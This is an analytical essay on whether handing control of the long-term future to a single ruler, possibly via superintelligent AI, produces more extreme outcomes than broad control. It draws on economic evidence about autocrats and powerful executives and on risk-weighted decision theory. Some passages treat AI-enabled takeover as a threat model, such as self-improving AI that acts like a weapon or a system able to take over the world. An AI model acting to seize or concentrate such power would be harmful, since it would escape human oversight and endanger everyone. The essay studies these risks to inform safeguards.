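The bad tail may be larger because value may have a ceiling but no floor. If there were a floor, adding any amount of misery to a miserable world already near it would make almost no difference, so a little extra happiness could justify doing so. In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill find this conclusion totally wrong. They think any bad future could be made twice as bad, for instance by making it larger. A ceiling is easier to accept, because it means nobody has to risk a wonderful future for a tiny chance of an even better one.

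On one of the views compared earlier, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, so a gamble between the two is worth taking only if the best is more than 10,000 times as likely as the worst. If the worst were worth −1, the best would only have to be more likely.

Another possible reason is that doing good is harder than doing harm. A ruler who wants the best future may have to get many moral questions right at once, as in the earlier model where value is a product of factors. A ruler who wants to cause misery doesn't need to answer most of them, because nearly everyone agrees that agony is bad for whoever feels it.

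However, this contrast applies to doing a lot of harm, not to doing as much as possible. The worst feasible future is also a narrow target, because a ruler would have to want as much suffering as possible, work out which minds could suffer most, and fill the galaxies with them. A tyrant who tortures a million enemies does terrible harm, but far less than that.

A future could also contain vast suffering that nobody wanted. For example, a ruler might create an enormous workforce of digital minds, or run detailed simulations of history, without asking whether the minds involved were miserable. Happiness could arise by accident in the same way, so this makes the bad tail larger than the good one only if accidental misery is more common than accidental happiness or counts for more.

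Many people think suffering counts for more than happiness. If it counts a hundred times as much, even a future that is 99% happy has negative value, as in the section on trade. For people who care only about preventing suffering, there is no good tail, and the only benefit of a wider spread of outcomes is the chance of less suffering than expected.

### Whether anyone would want suffering on that scale

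Defenders of concentrated control reply that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Some argue that under past dictators, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. If secure power removes the other motives for cruelty, as the optimists in the last section expect, terrible outcomes might occur only under the rare rulers who enjoy cruelty.

Even a cruel ruler's harm might be mostly local. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that people who seek power rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. The places the ruler saw directly might be bad, those within easy reach somewhat bad, and most of the universe pretty good. If one galaxy in 20 billion were miserable and the others flourished, the loss would be negligible on a linear view. It would matter much more on the bounded views from earlier sections,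 on which one star's worth of suffering can spoil an otherwise good universe.

Another reader replied that most people do have opinions about how everyone else should live, and that some of them are ugly. A ruler who cared only about power would also have no reason to leave distant galaxies to anyone else. Such a ruler might convert all the matter within reach into stored energy to stay alive for as long as physics allows. That would waste almost everything, but a universe with hardly anyone in it is worth about zero, which is much better than a universe of misery.

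Readers also disagreed about whether a ruler would keep other people alive. One argued that most human desires, apart from physical ones, involve other people, so a ruler who wanted unconditional love, or wanted everyone to cower in fear, would need humans around. The reply was that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than any human, so the ruler might not miss us. A ruler who wanted to be feared could do more harm by keeping people than by replacing them.

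Some people want others to suffer because they think it is deserved, and the claim that few people want suffering for its own sake also leaves them out. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who might include everyone outside their ideology. Such people need not be sadists. In the survey about everlasting punishment from the section on trade, the wish to create a hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25), and about as much or slightly more with several measures of fanaticism. More than half of respondents also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

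There are good reasons to doubt these answers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion, that the samples did not represent their countries, and that many participants contradicted themselves. The questions were also abstract, and according to the article, no serious theologian is known to have proposed that humans build a hell. The true proportion is probably far below the 11–25% found in each country, but as the table of rulers shows, a trait that only 1% of people have can be common among those who take power.

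### When the bet breaks even

The chance of a terrible ruler and the badness of the result can be combined in a simple example. Suppose broad control would produce a future worth 0.3. A single ruler would produce one worth 0.5, except for a probability b that the ruler is terrible and the future is worth −L. The expected value with a single ruler is

0.5 × (1 − b) − b × L,

which is higher than 0.3 only if L is less than 0.2/b − 0.5. The last column of the table shows how the limit changes if a ruler who isn't terrible produces a future worth 0.35 instead of 0.5.

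| Chance of a terrible ruler (b) | Concentrated control wins if L is below | The same, if other rulers produce 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5 | 4.65 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |

One writer expects secure power to improve most rulers, but still estimates a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome under the individuals most likely to gain control of superintelligent AI. The writer puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% and calls all these figures very uncertain. Every value of b in the table is therefore compatible with an unusually optimistic view of rulers.

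Whether the bet is worth taking within that range depends on L. If the worst futures are about as bad as the best ones are good, L is 1, and the single ruler is better if b is below about 13%. If suffering counts ten times as much, L might be 10, and b would have to be below 1.9%. If L is 10,000, b would have to be below one in 50,000, and nobody could be that sure about a future ruler's character.

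Uncertainty about L makes the bet less attractive than it would be if L were known to have a typical value. If L is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its average is 50.5, and b has to be below 0.4%. Someone who thinks terrible rulers would usually do limited harm could still reject the bet because of a small chance that one of them would do far more.

The value of the ordinary outcome matters as much as the size of the disaster. The example assumes that a typical ruler does considerably better than a large population. That assumption is hard to defend on a linear view, since a kind ruler might make everyone alive happy and leave the galaxies empty. If a typical ruler produces less than 0.3, concentrated control is the worse bet even when b is zero. Selection can weaken the bet both by making terrible rulers more common and by making the other rulers worse.

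### The worst actor under broad control

The example is too generous to broad control because it assumes that broad control always produces 0.3 and never goes badly wrong. The destroyers in an earlier section are one example of how adding controllers can cause a disaster. Defenders of concentrated control worry about a more general version of this danger, in which most people have AI systems that can invent new weapons and build more capable AI systems.

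An AI system that can improve itself might come to give its owner far more power than it did at first, like a gun that turns into a nuclear bomb. If new weapons favour whoever attacks first, being careful doesn't protect people, and the most vicious person with access decides what happens to everyone. Defence needs the advantage in every kind of conflict, because an attacker can choose one where defence is weaker. If defence has a 95% chance of having the advantage in each of ten independent areas, such as biological weapons, drones and hacking, it has about a 60% chance of having it in all ten.

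Society could try to stop people from building such weapons by watching everything they do with computers and factories. But whoever ran that surveillance would have enormous power, so the attempt to keep control broad might concentrate it.

Critics reply that defences spread along with weapons. If one person uses AI to design a virus, someone else can use AI to help design a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and government AI systems can stop attacks from a home computer. The largest weapons are also the easiest to detect. An AI system that could take over today's world might be harmless in a future where everyone else has better technology, so individuals may remain unable to threaten the whole world.

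The reply is more convincing for weapons that defenders have time to study than for ones that do most of their damage immediately. A cure for a virus may come too late for the first people infected. Neither side has much evidence about weapons that don't exist yet, and past experience is a limited guide because earlier technologies didn't help their owners invent new ones so quickly.

Suppose that spreading dangerous technology adds a 20% chance of extinction, which is worth 0. The expected value of broad control drops from 0.3 to 0.24, and the limits on L rise from 19.5, 3.5 and 1.5 to 25.5, 4.7 and 2.1. This strengthens the case for concentrated control modestly. The case becomes much stronger if broad control leads to a struggle that the most vicious person wins and then rules. If broad control is as likely as a single ruler to end in a future worth −L, the size of L no longer favours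 either side, and the single ruler is better because the ordinary outcome under that ruler is better.

However, this is an argument against giving everyone dangerous AI, and people can share decisions about the future without each having the means to build weapons. Companies already offer AI to many customers while restricting what it will help them do. A population could vote on such restrictions for much more powerful systems, provided no company, hacker or head of state could secretly remove them.

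The writer who gives the 1–10% estimate concedes that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, and that a democratically directed group would be much better still. If the members couldn't gain anything by fighting one another, roughly averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values. The sampling model supports this. If each member of a council of five has an independent 5% chance of being terrible, the chance that most of them are terrible is about 0.1%. Such a council could also stop dangerous technology from spreading, so that danger is no reason to prefer a single ruler.

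The concession depends on how the council is chosen and how it makes decisions. Five people who rose through the same ruthless party would not be independent draws. Averaging also wouldn't protect anyone if the members divided the galaxies and left one another alone. A council of five would have a 23% chance of including at least one terrible person, who could then do anything with a fifth of the universe.

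## Whether concentrated power has produced more varied results in states and firms

So far, only models have supported the claim that fewer controllers produce a wider spread of outcomes. Nobody can measure that spread for the long-term future, but economists have measured it for growth under dictators and for share prices under powerful chief executives. Much of this work goes back to a 1991 conjecture by the economist Raaj Sah that centralised societies would have more volatile economies. He and Joseph Stiglitz had already built a model of organisations in which bad results come from errors of judgement, even when everyone means well.

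### How organisations pass or stop errors

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, managers decide which projects to accept and sometimes misjudge them. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, managers decide separately, so a project that one rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, summarise the result for groups whose members must all agree. A larger group stops more bad projects but also more good ones, so its results are less extreme in both directions.

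Suppose a country considers a major reform that is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth −1). Doing nothing is worth 0. Each official accepts 70% of good reforms and 30% of bad ones, independently of the others. In the last row of the table, two officials each govern half the country and consider different reforms.

| Who decides | Good reforms accepted | Bad reforms accepted | Expected value | Standard deviation |
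|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Two officials who must agree | 49% | 9% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Two officials, either of whom can act for everyone | 91% | 51% | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Two officials with half the country each | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Adding a second official narrows the spread of outcomes if the two must agree or if each governs a separate territory. It widens the spread if either can commit the whole country alone, which is the problem with destroyers discussed in an earlier section. Whether Sah's conjecture holds therefore depends on how a society shares power as well as on how many people hold it.

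The averages in the table are equal only because good and bad reforms are equally common and officials make both kinds of mistake equally often. If 80% of reforms were good, one official would average 0.50 and two who must agree would average 0.37. If only 20% were good, one official would average −0.10, a net harm, and the pair would average 0.03. Adams and colleagues note that the model makes no general prediction about whether larger groups do better on average.

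### Growth under autocracy and democracy

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, trace the description of autocracy as a "risky gamble" to the economist Dani Rodrik, who wrote in 2000. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's conjecture and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and more over time within an autocracy than within a democracy. Both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies. Bryan Caplan, on the blog *Bet On It*, reports their main finding as a variance of growth 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation a little over twice as large.

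Caplan doubts the Communist bloc's growth figures, which look bogus in hindsight, but the pattern does not depend on one period. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* uses data on more than 180 political units, some going back to 1789, and finds more variation among autocracies than among democracies in both the short and long term.

A dictatorship that alternates between booms and slumps may still have ordinary growth over thirty years, so variation over time has to be separated from variation between countries. For a bet on one controller, long-run differences between regimes matter more than the swings, although the swings also seem to depend on how a society shares power. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, used several methods for separating cause from correlation in data from 1960 to 2019 and concluded that democracy makes output less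 volatile. *Democracy and Policy Stability* supports an explanation close to Sah and Stiglitz's, that spreading authority leads to steadier choices when nobody is sure which policy is best. Democracies do change their budgets and trade policies less from year to year.

None of this shows that dictators themselves cause the wide differences between autocracies. NYU DRI's *Stories our data tells us* (2011), part of a series from New York University's Development Research Institute, lists three explanations:

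1. Some autocrats are benevolent and others malevolent, as with Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Mobutu in Zaire.
2. Autocracies tend to be poor, and poor countries measure their economies badly.
3. Unstable growth leads to autocracy, instead of the other way round.

The second explanation cannot fully explain the gap in long-term growth, because the gap remains when researchers exclude richer countries. But measurement is a problem. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that checked official statistics against the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. If some autocracies exaggerate more than others, the best performers may look better than they were.

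Very good results may also be rarer than the idea of a gamble implies. Rizio and Skali (2020) examined leaders from 1858 to 2010 and counted autocrats whose countries grew faster or slower than average. Autocrats with faster growth were no more common than chance would predict, while those with slower growth were significantly more common. If that is right, autocracy adds more bad results than good ones. However, growth during a leader's term is a poor guide to what the leader achieved, which weakens any attempt to count good and bad autocrats.

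### What changes when a leader dies

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth around a change in leadership could be a cause of it rather than a result of it. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 usable deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

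The variance of changes in growth was 31% larger around these deaths than at other times. If leaders made no difference, it would have been no larger. From this, Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. After twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer than it would otherwise have been.

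The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points a year. The researchers detected no effect in democracies. It was stronger under autocrats whom no party or legislature could restrain. The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average. Some successors were much better and others much worse, which fits the idea that a new ruler is a gamble.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers make it look. With only 57 deaths, the main test gave a 6% chance of seeing such large changes if leaders had no effect. A second test, based on ranking the changes, put the chance below 2%, but this rose to 17% when Jones and Olken skipped two more years after each death to allow for disruption. The method also compares each leader only with a successor, so if two powerful leaders come from the same party and govern in the same way, it will find no effect. Jones and Olken found no unusual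 change in wars, but wars are too rare for a sample of this size to settle whether leaders affect them.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, reached a similar estimate by a different method, using growth data from 153 countries. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders but kept the length of each term the same. If leaders matter, growth should match the real terms more closely than the shuffled ones, and it did in all but three of a thousand shuffles. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, with larger effects in autocracies than in democracies. Their method uses every change of leader, including changes that poor growth may have caused, but their simulations suggest that this hardly biases the test.

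Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, but this is a share of the standard deviation. An effect of 1.5 percentage points is a quarter of the 6-point standard deviation of growth in their data, but only about 6% of the variance. Even on estimates that favour the importance of leaders, most of the variation in annual growth has other causes.

### How much of the gamble is luck

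Easterly and Pennings used data on roughly 1,100 leaders in about 125 countries between 1951 and 2014 to estimate which leaders were good or bad for growth. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region at the same time and with growth under the country's other leaders. To allow for luck, they then shrank each estimate towards zero, and they shrank it most for short terms and erratic economies.

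Of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data, 602 had effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The remaining 44 included some famous autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Idi Amin. They also included four Japanese prime ministers with good records, and Eisenhower and Nixon with bad ones. Deng Xiaoping was not among the 44, partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because it was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have an effect distinguishable from zero.

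Leaders may still have some effect. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leader quality has a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and transition countries and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap that could be due to chance. Year-to-year noise differs much more between the two groups, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points in the first and 2.6 in the second.

For leaders who stay in office for eight years, these estimates imply the following variances in average growth:

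| Source of variance (in squared percentage points) | Autocracies and transition countries | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Year-to-year noise | 3.11 | 0.86 |
| Total | 5.45 | 2.12 |

Leaders account for only about 22% of the extra variance in the first group, and noise accounts for two thirds. Easterly (2011) had argued similarly, in an early draft of *Benevolent Autocrats*, that growth varies far more within a leader's time in office than between leaders.

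Some of this noise comes from rulers' own decisions. The model gives each leader a constant effect, so if a dictator introduces a disastrous farm policy and abandons it three years later, much of the damage counts as noise. Unchecked power could cause this kind of instability even if every dictator were equally good on average. The noise would also matter less under a ruler who stayed much longer. Over a hundred years, its variance in autocracies would drop to about 0.25, while the leader's contribution would still be 1.82 if the effect stayed constant. The identity of a permanent ruler could therefore matter far more than these short reigns suggest.

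Even a complete record of a leader's rule often reveals little about how well they governed, which makes it hard to choose a benevolent dictator by past performance. Easterly and Pennings ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true effect. Judging leaders by average growth during their terms gave a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points. The best available method reduced this to 1.3.

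The method cannot prove that a leader caused the growth it credits to them, and it underrates leaders whose reforms raised growth after they left office. The leader with the worst score, Raoul Cédras of Haiti, took power in a coup that led other countries to impose crippling sanctions. The coup plainly hurt Haiti's economy, but Cédras's score does not measure how well he managed that economy.

### Autocrats whom someone can remove

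Some autocrats answer to nobody, while others answer to a party or an army. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) asks why some autocracies perform much better than others. In its model, a leader depends on a selectorate, a group whose support keeps the leader in office. The selectorate can remove a leader who governs badly, but it will do so only if its members expect to keep their own power afterwards.

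Besley and Kudamatsu identified periods of successful autocracy and looked in each for a selectorate, the group that chooses the leader, that could replace a leader without losing power. As the theory predicts, successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. When a leader died of natural causes, the selectorates in successful autocracies seem to have been able to name a successor and stay in power. Case studies chosen for their success are weak evidence of what causes it, since a growing economy could itself help a ruling group survive a change of leader.

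*The Personalist Penalty* compares average growth in democracies, autocracies with working institutions, and personalist regimes, where one person or a small elite holds power. It repeats the comparison with eight sets of output data, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule. Whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the shortfall is concentrated in the personalist regimes. Autocracies with working institutions grow about as fast as democracies. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* also finds that single-party regimes grow faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, but it finds no benefit from stronger legislative constraints or a larger support coalition.

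So the worst form of autocracy for growth is the one that most resembles a single controller. The averages in Sah and Stiglitz's model were equal only under convenient assumptions. In practice, concentrating power in one person seems to lower average growth and make it less predictable.

### Powerful chief executives

Companies offer another test, because some chief executives dominate their firms and others share decisions with colleagues. Adams and colleagues studied 336 companies on the 1998 Fortune 500 list, excluding banks and utilities, from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if that person had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or held the main leadership titles without a separate president or chief operating officer.

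They combined these three signs into an index and compared the 20% of companies with the most powerful chief executives to the 20% with the least powerful. After adjusting for movements in the whole stock market, they found that the standard deviation of average monthly returns was 1.4% in the first group and 0.7% in the second. Both the best and the worst performers were in the first group. The researchers found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average.

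Founders made the most difference. After controls for industry, size, age and other features, a company's monthly returns were typically 18.5% further from what the market would predict if a founder was still in charge. They were 4.6% further when the chief executive was the only manager on the board. Holding several titles had no clear effect by itself. Power also mattered much more in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, which fits the theory well. But a chief executive's role in choosing directors, which might also seem a sign of power, was not connected with the spread of results.

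Adams and colleagues found little sign of the reverse effect, in which volatile companies give their chief executives more power in a crisis. Companies were more likely to have extreme returns after their chief executive became the only manager on the board, but extreme returns did not make that change more likely. To test the effect of founders, they used the number of founders and whether those founders had died as instrumental variables, since neither should directly affect returns decades later. This more than quadrupled the estimated effect on volatility, implying that a founder nearly doubles the volatility of an average company. That is hard to believe, and may mean that companies still run by founders differ in ways the controls miss.

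Berry and Fowler's test raises a further doubt because it found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. This result and Adams and colleagues' could both be right if most large companies restrain their leaders so well that it hardly matters who they are, while a few founders take their companies to extremes. Berry and Fowler's method also often misses small effects. Still, if replacing a chief executive rarely changes a company's results, some of the extra spread that Adams and colleagues found probably comes from the kind of company that keeps a powerful chief executive.

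### What carries over to the long-term future

Growth and share prices are poor measures of moral value. An economy can grow quickly while its government tortures prisoners, and we can't tell from a country's growth rate what its ruler would do with control of a galaxy. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, by Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, therefore uses broader development outcomes in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019 to measure how far governments served their people's long-term interests.

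On this measure of development, a democracy was at least as likely as an autocracy to exceed any given score. Anyone who prefers higher scores should therefore prefer a random democracy to a random autocracy, whatever their attitude to risk. Development is closer to moral value than economic growth is, although it leaves out animals, digital minds and distant galaxies. The finding that autocracies were no more likely to achieve very high scores counts against expecting a greater chance of very good outcomes when a single person controls the future.

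Millemaci and colleagues suspect that some autocracies grew rapidly because of the regimes' self-interest rather than unusual kindness. A dictator who needs taxes and soldiers has a reason to want a productive population. A future ruler with machines to do the work and the fighting would lose that reason. If self-interest produced most of the good results, they are weak evidence that a ruler who needed nobody would govern well. The bad results could also be worse, because a ruler who didn't need people could ruin their lives without losing income or protection.

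Past rulers also died, which cut some bad reigns short. According to Jones and Olken, output per person in Mozambique shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards. Their data cover what happened when a country had to replace its ruler, and a permanent ruler would prevent such a replacement.

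There have also always been many states. People could flee a bad government, as most Portuguese settlers fled Mozambique, and a failing country could copy a more successful neighbour. Other states could drive out a tyrant, as Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979. These options probably made national disasters smaller than they would have been under a world government. Having many states also protected the world as a whole, because good and bad rulers partly offset one another, as in the sampling model.

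Finally, the historical samples are too small to reveal very rare kinds of ruler. Easterly and Pennings individually assessed about 470 leaders who governed outside established democracies. If one ruler in a thousand were far better or far worse than the rest, a random group of 470 would have a 62% chance of including no such ruler.

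## What different attitudes to risk say about the bet

Two people can agree on how good and how likely each possible future is and still disagree about whether to bet on a single ruler. Suppose broad control would certainly produce a future worth 30, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100. A single ruler has a 30% chance of producing the best future, a 60% chance of producing one worth 20, and a 10% chance of producing one worth −40. The ruler's expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × (−40) = 38. Anyone who maximises expected value therefore chooses the ruler, despite a 70% chance of a worse future than broad control would produce.

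### Diminishing value and caution about value

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers more on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

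Sheila makes this choice because she weights the bad outcome by more than its probability. Her hundredth species would please her as much as her first, so diminishing pleasure can't explain it. A birdwatcher who enjoyed each new species less than the last might choose the same reserve while maximising expected pleasure. Economists usually use "risk aversion" to describe this second birdwatcher, but Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, reserves the term for people like Sheila.

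The figures above measure value, so they already include any diminishing returns, and a person who refuses the bet on a ruler has to be cautious about value itself. Suppose instead that the figures measured some resource, and that value was found by adding 40 to the amount and taking the square root. Broad control would then be worth 8.37 and the ruler 8.20 on average, so a person could refuse the ruler and still maximise expected value. This is another example of Jensen's inequality.

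That caution makes sense only if the figures don't come from judgements about gambles. The figures on MacAskill's scale from the first section do come from such judgements, and anyone who accepts the axioms behind that scale has to choose the ruler. The figures here therefore stand for something a moral theory can measure directly, such as total wellbeing.

### The calculation

The best-known theory that permits Sheila's kind of caution is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. As *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) explains, the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, since a person is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p)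 = p², which shrinks the weight of unlikely improvements, and an adventurous person might use the square root of p, which enlarges it.

| Outcome under the ruler | Improvement on the outcome below | Chance of at least this much | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | (starting point) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.548 |

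For the cautious person, the ruler is worth −40 + 60 × 0.81 + 80 × 0.09 = 15.8, so broad control is better. For the adventurous person, the ruler is worth −40 + 60 × 0.949 + 80 × 0.548 = 60.7, which is much better than broad control. The figure of 15.8 is also the average result of drawing two such rulers independently and always getting the worse one.

Much less caution than this is enough to justify refusing the ruler. If r(p) is p raised to some power, broad control is the better choice once the power exceeds about 1.26. A person at that threshold would be indifferent between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a guaranteed 42. Anyone who would accept a guaranteed amount below 42 in place of that gamble should refuse the ruler.

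Stefánsson also considers loss aversion, which gives a loss relative to the status quo more weight than an equal gain. If broad control is the status quo and losses count three times as much as gains, switching to the ruler is worth 0.3 × 70 − 3 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 70) = −18. The ordinary outcome, worth 20, counts as a loss because broad control is worth 30, and it lowers the total nearly as much as the terrible outcome does.

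### Whether such caution is rational

The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, the axiom requires people choosing between options to ignore whatever the options have in common.

Suppose there is an 11% chance that a population will have to choose between broad control, worth 30, and a ruler who would produce 50 in ten cases out of eleven and 0 in the eleventh. In the other 89% of cases, the choice never arises and the future is worth 30 anyway. A person who squares probabilities values a plan to refuse the ruler at 30 and a plan to accept at 29.6. If those 89% of cases end in extinction instead, refusing is worth 0.36 and accepting 0.5, so the person now prefers to accept because of a change in cases that the choice can't affect.

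Buchak replies that probabilities and utilities alone do not settle how to value a gamble. People also have to decide how much to sacrifice in the worse cases to gain in the better ones, and averaging by probability is only one way of deciding. On this view the switch is reasonable, because the importance of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. Accepting the gamble in the first version means giving up a guaranteed 30, whereas in the second version refusing guarantees nothing.

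The cautious person has a further problem in the first version. If the choice does arise, the 89% no longer applies and the ruler has a 10/11 chance of producing 50. The person now values that at 41.3 and accepts, despite having planned to refuse. Beforehand, they would have given up as much as 0.4 in value to have someone stop them. *On The Independence Axiom* recounts the standard argument that anyone who violates the axioms can be exploited in this way, which is known as a money pump.

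One solution is to make a plan and stick to it. Stefánsson notes that some philosophers think it irrational to follow an old plan against one's present preferences. But legislatures often bind themselves in advance, for example by making it illegal to interfere with a central bank's interest rate. A constitution that forbids one-person rule could bind a cautious population in the same way.

Zhao gives another argument for maximising expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, which is that when people consider a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise it every time. Stefánsson gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. Someone who squares probabilities would refuse one such gamble, valuing it at −0.25, but accept three independent ones together, valuing them at 0.09.

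The same is true of rulers. If ten territories each had an independently chosen ruler, and the value of the future were the average across the territories, the cautious person would value the arrangement at just over 30 and narrowly prefer it to broad control. So the objection to a single ruler is that it stakes everything on one draw. A permanent ruler of the whole future does this, and Stefánsson's argument does not apply to gambles that are catastrophic or that nobody can stop.

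### When caution favours extinction

Caution about value can lead to the disturbing conclusion that human extinction is preferable to survival. Pettigrew imagines that humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a long, happy future and a one-in-ten-million chance of an equally long and intense miserable one. Because the happy future is a hundred times as likely, anyone who maximises expected value should want humanity to survive. But if r(p) is p to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. A moderately risk-averse altruist would then choose an intervention that slightly raises the chance of extinction over one that slightly lowers it.

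The ruler example works the same way if the terrible outcome is worth −200 instead of −40. The ruler's expected value would then be 22, which is still better than extinction, but someone who squares probabilities would value the ruler at −14.6, which is worse than extinction.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction, and expects many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. The argument's conclusion depends on how valuable the happy future would be. If art, science and other achievements multiplied that value by more than about 2.5, the preference for extinction would disappear at a power of 1.5, but at a power of 1.6 it would remain even if the value were multiplied by eight.

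Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a person who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever someone's attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They add that attempts to bring about extinction would probably make misery more likely. Cautious people therefore have a strong reason to prevent the worst kinds of rule and little reason to favor extinction.

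### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to avoid assuming any particular attitude to risk. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Nearly everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Taken by itself, the ruler does not dominate broad control, because broad control is certain to reach a value of 30 and the ruler has only a 30% chance of doing so.

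But people who care about the total value in the universe are also uncertain about what their choice doesn't affect, such as how alien civilisations are faring. Tarsney proves that enough of this background uncertainty can make an option with a higher expected value dominant. If the background total could range from vast misery to vast happiness, the ruler's −40 barely changes the chance of a terrible total, while the higher average raises the chance of reaching any given level.

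In the example, suppose the background value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve whose tails shrink exponentially. Once its standard deviation exceeds about 170, the ruler dominates broad control, and even the most cautious person who respects dominance has to accept the ruler. If the background value instead follows a bell curve, whose tails shrink faster, extremely low totals are more likely under the ruler whatever its standard deviation, so dominance never holds.

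A standard deviation of 170 is 1.7 times the gap between extinction and the best future humanity could create. That much uncertainty is plausible if the universe contains many other civilisations. If humanity is alone, the choice of controller determines most of the value there will ever be, so caution can still matter. People who care only about humanity and its descendants can also ignore the argument.

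### Unknown probabilities and tiny ones

Nobody knows that a ruler has a 10% chance of being terrible. Some people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. One way to model this is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the probabilities that seem reasonable. Suppose the chance of a terrible ruler is somewhere between 5% and 25%, and that other rulers are still twice as likely to produce 20 as 100. The ruler's expected value is then between 25 and 42. On this model, an ambiguity-averse person uses 25 and refuses the bet. Someone who treats every chance in the range as equally likely gets about 34 and accepts.

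However, the value of broad control is uncertain too. If its expected value could be anywhere between 20 and 40, an ambiguity-averse person compares the low end, 20, with the ruler's 25 and chooses the ruler. Ambiguity aversion favours broad control only if the results of broad control are easier to predict than the ruler's, and for a civilisation spread across galaxies they may not be.

Very small probabilities are a problem for expected value itself. Suppose value has no upper limit, and a would-be ruler would almost certainly waste everything but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a future worth 10¹⁵. The expected value is 1,000, far more than the 30 that broad control guarantees. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous value dominate decisions. Squaring the probability reduces the ruler's value to a billionth of a unit, while taking the square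 root of the probability raises it to a billion.

Tarsney thinks people may take long shots but don't have to. Background uncertainty supports this view, because it is much harder for an option to dominate the alternatives when its advantage depends on a minuscule chance of an extreme payoff.

Rejecting fanaticism altogether is hard. Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a 1% cut in the chance of success in return for a payoff a million times as large. Each trade seems reasonable, but after about 2,750 of them a near-certainty has become a one-in-a-trillion chance. To avoid ending up there, a person has to refuse one of these trades even though it differs very little from the one before.

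A ceiling on value would stop the sequence, because the payoffs could not keep growing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that views with such a ceiling imply extreme caution near it and risk-seeking near the floor. People in a wonderful society would refuse almost any gamble, while people in a dreadful one would have so little left to lose that they would welcome a ruler with a small chance of improving it.

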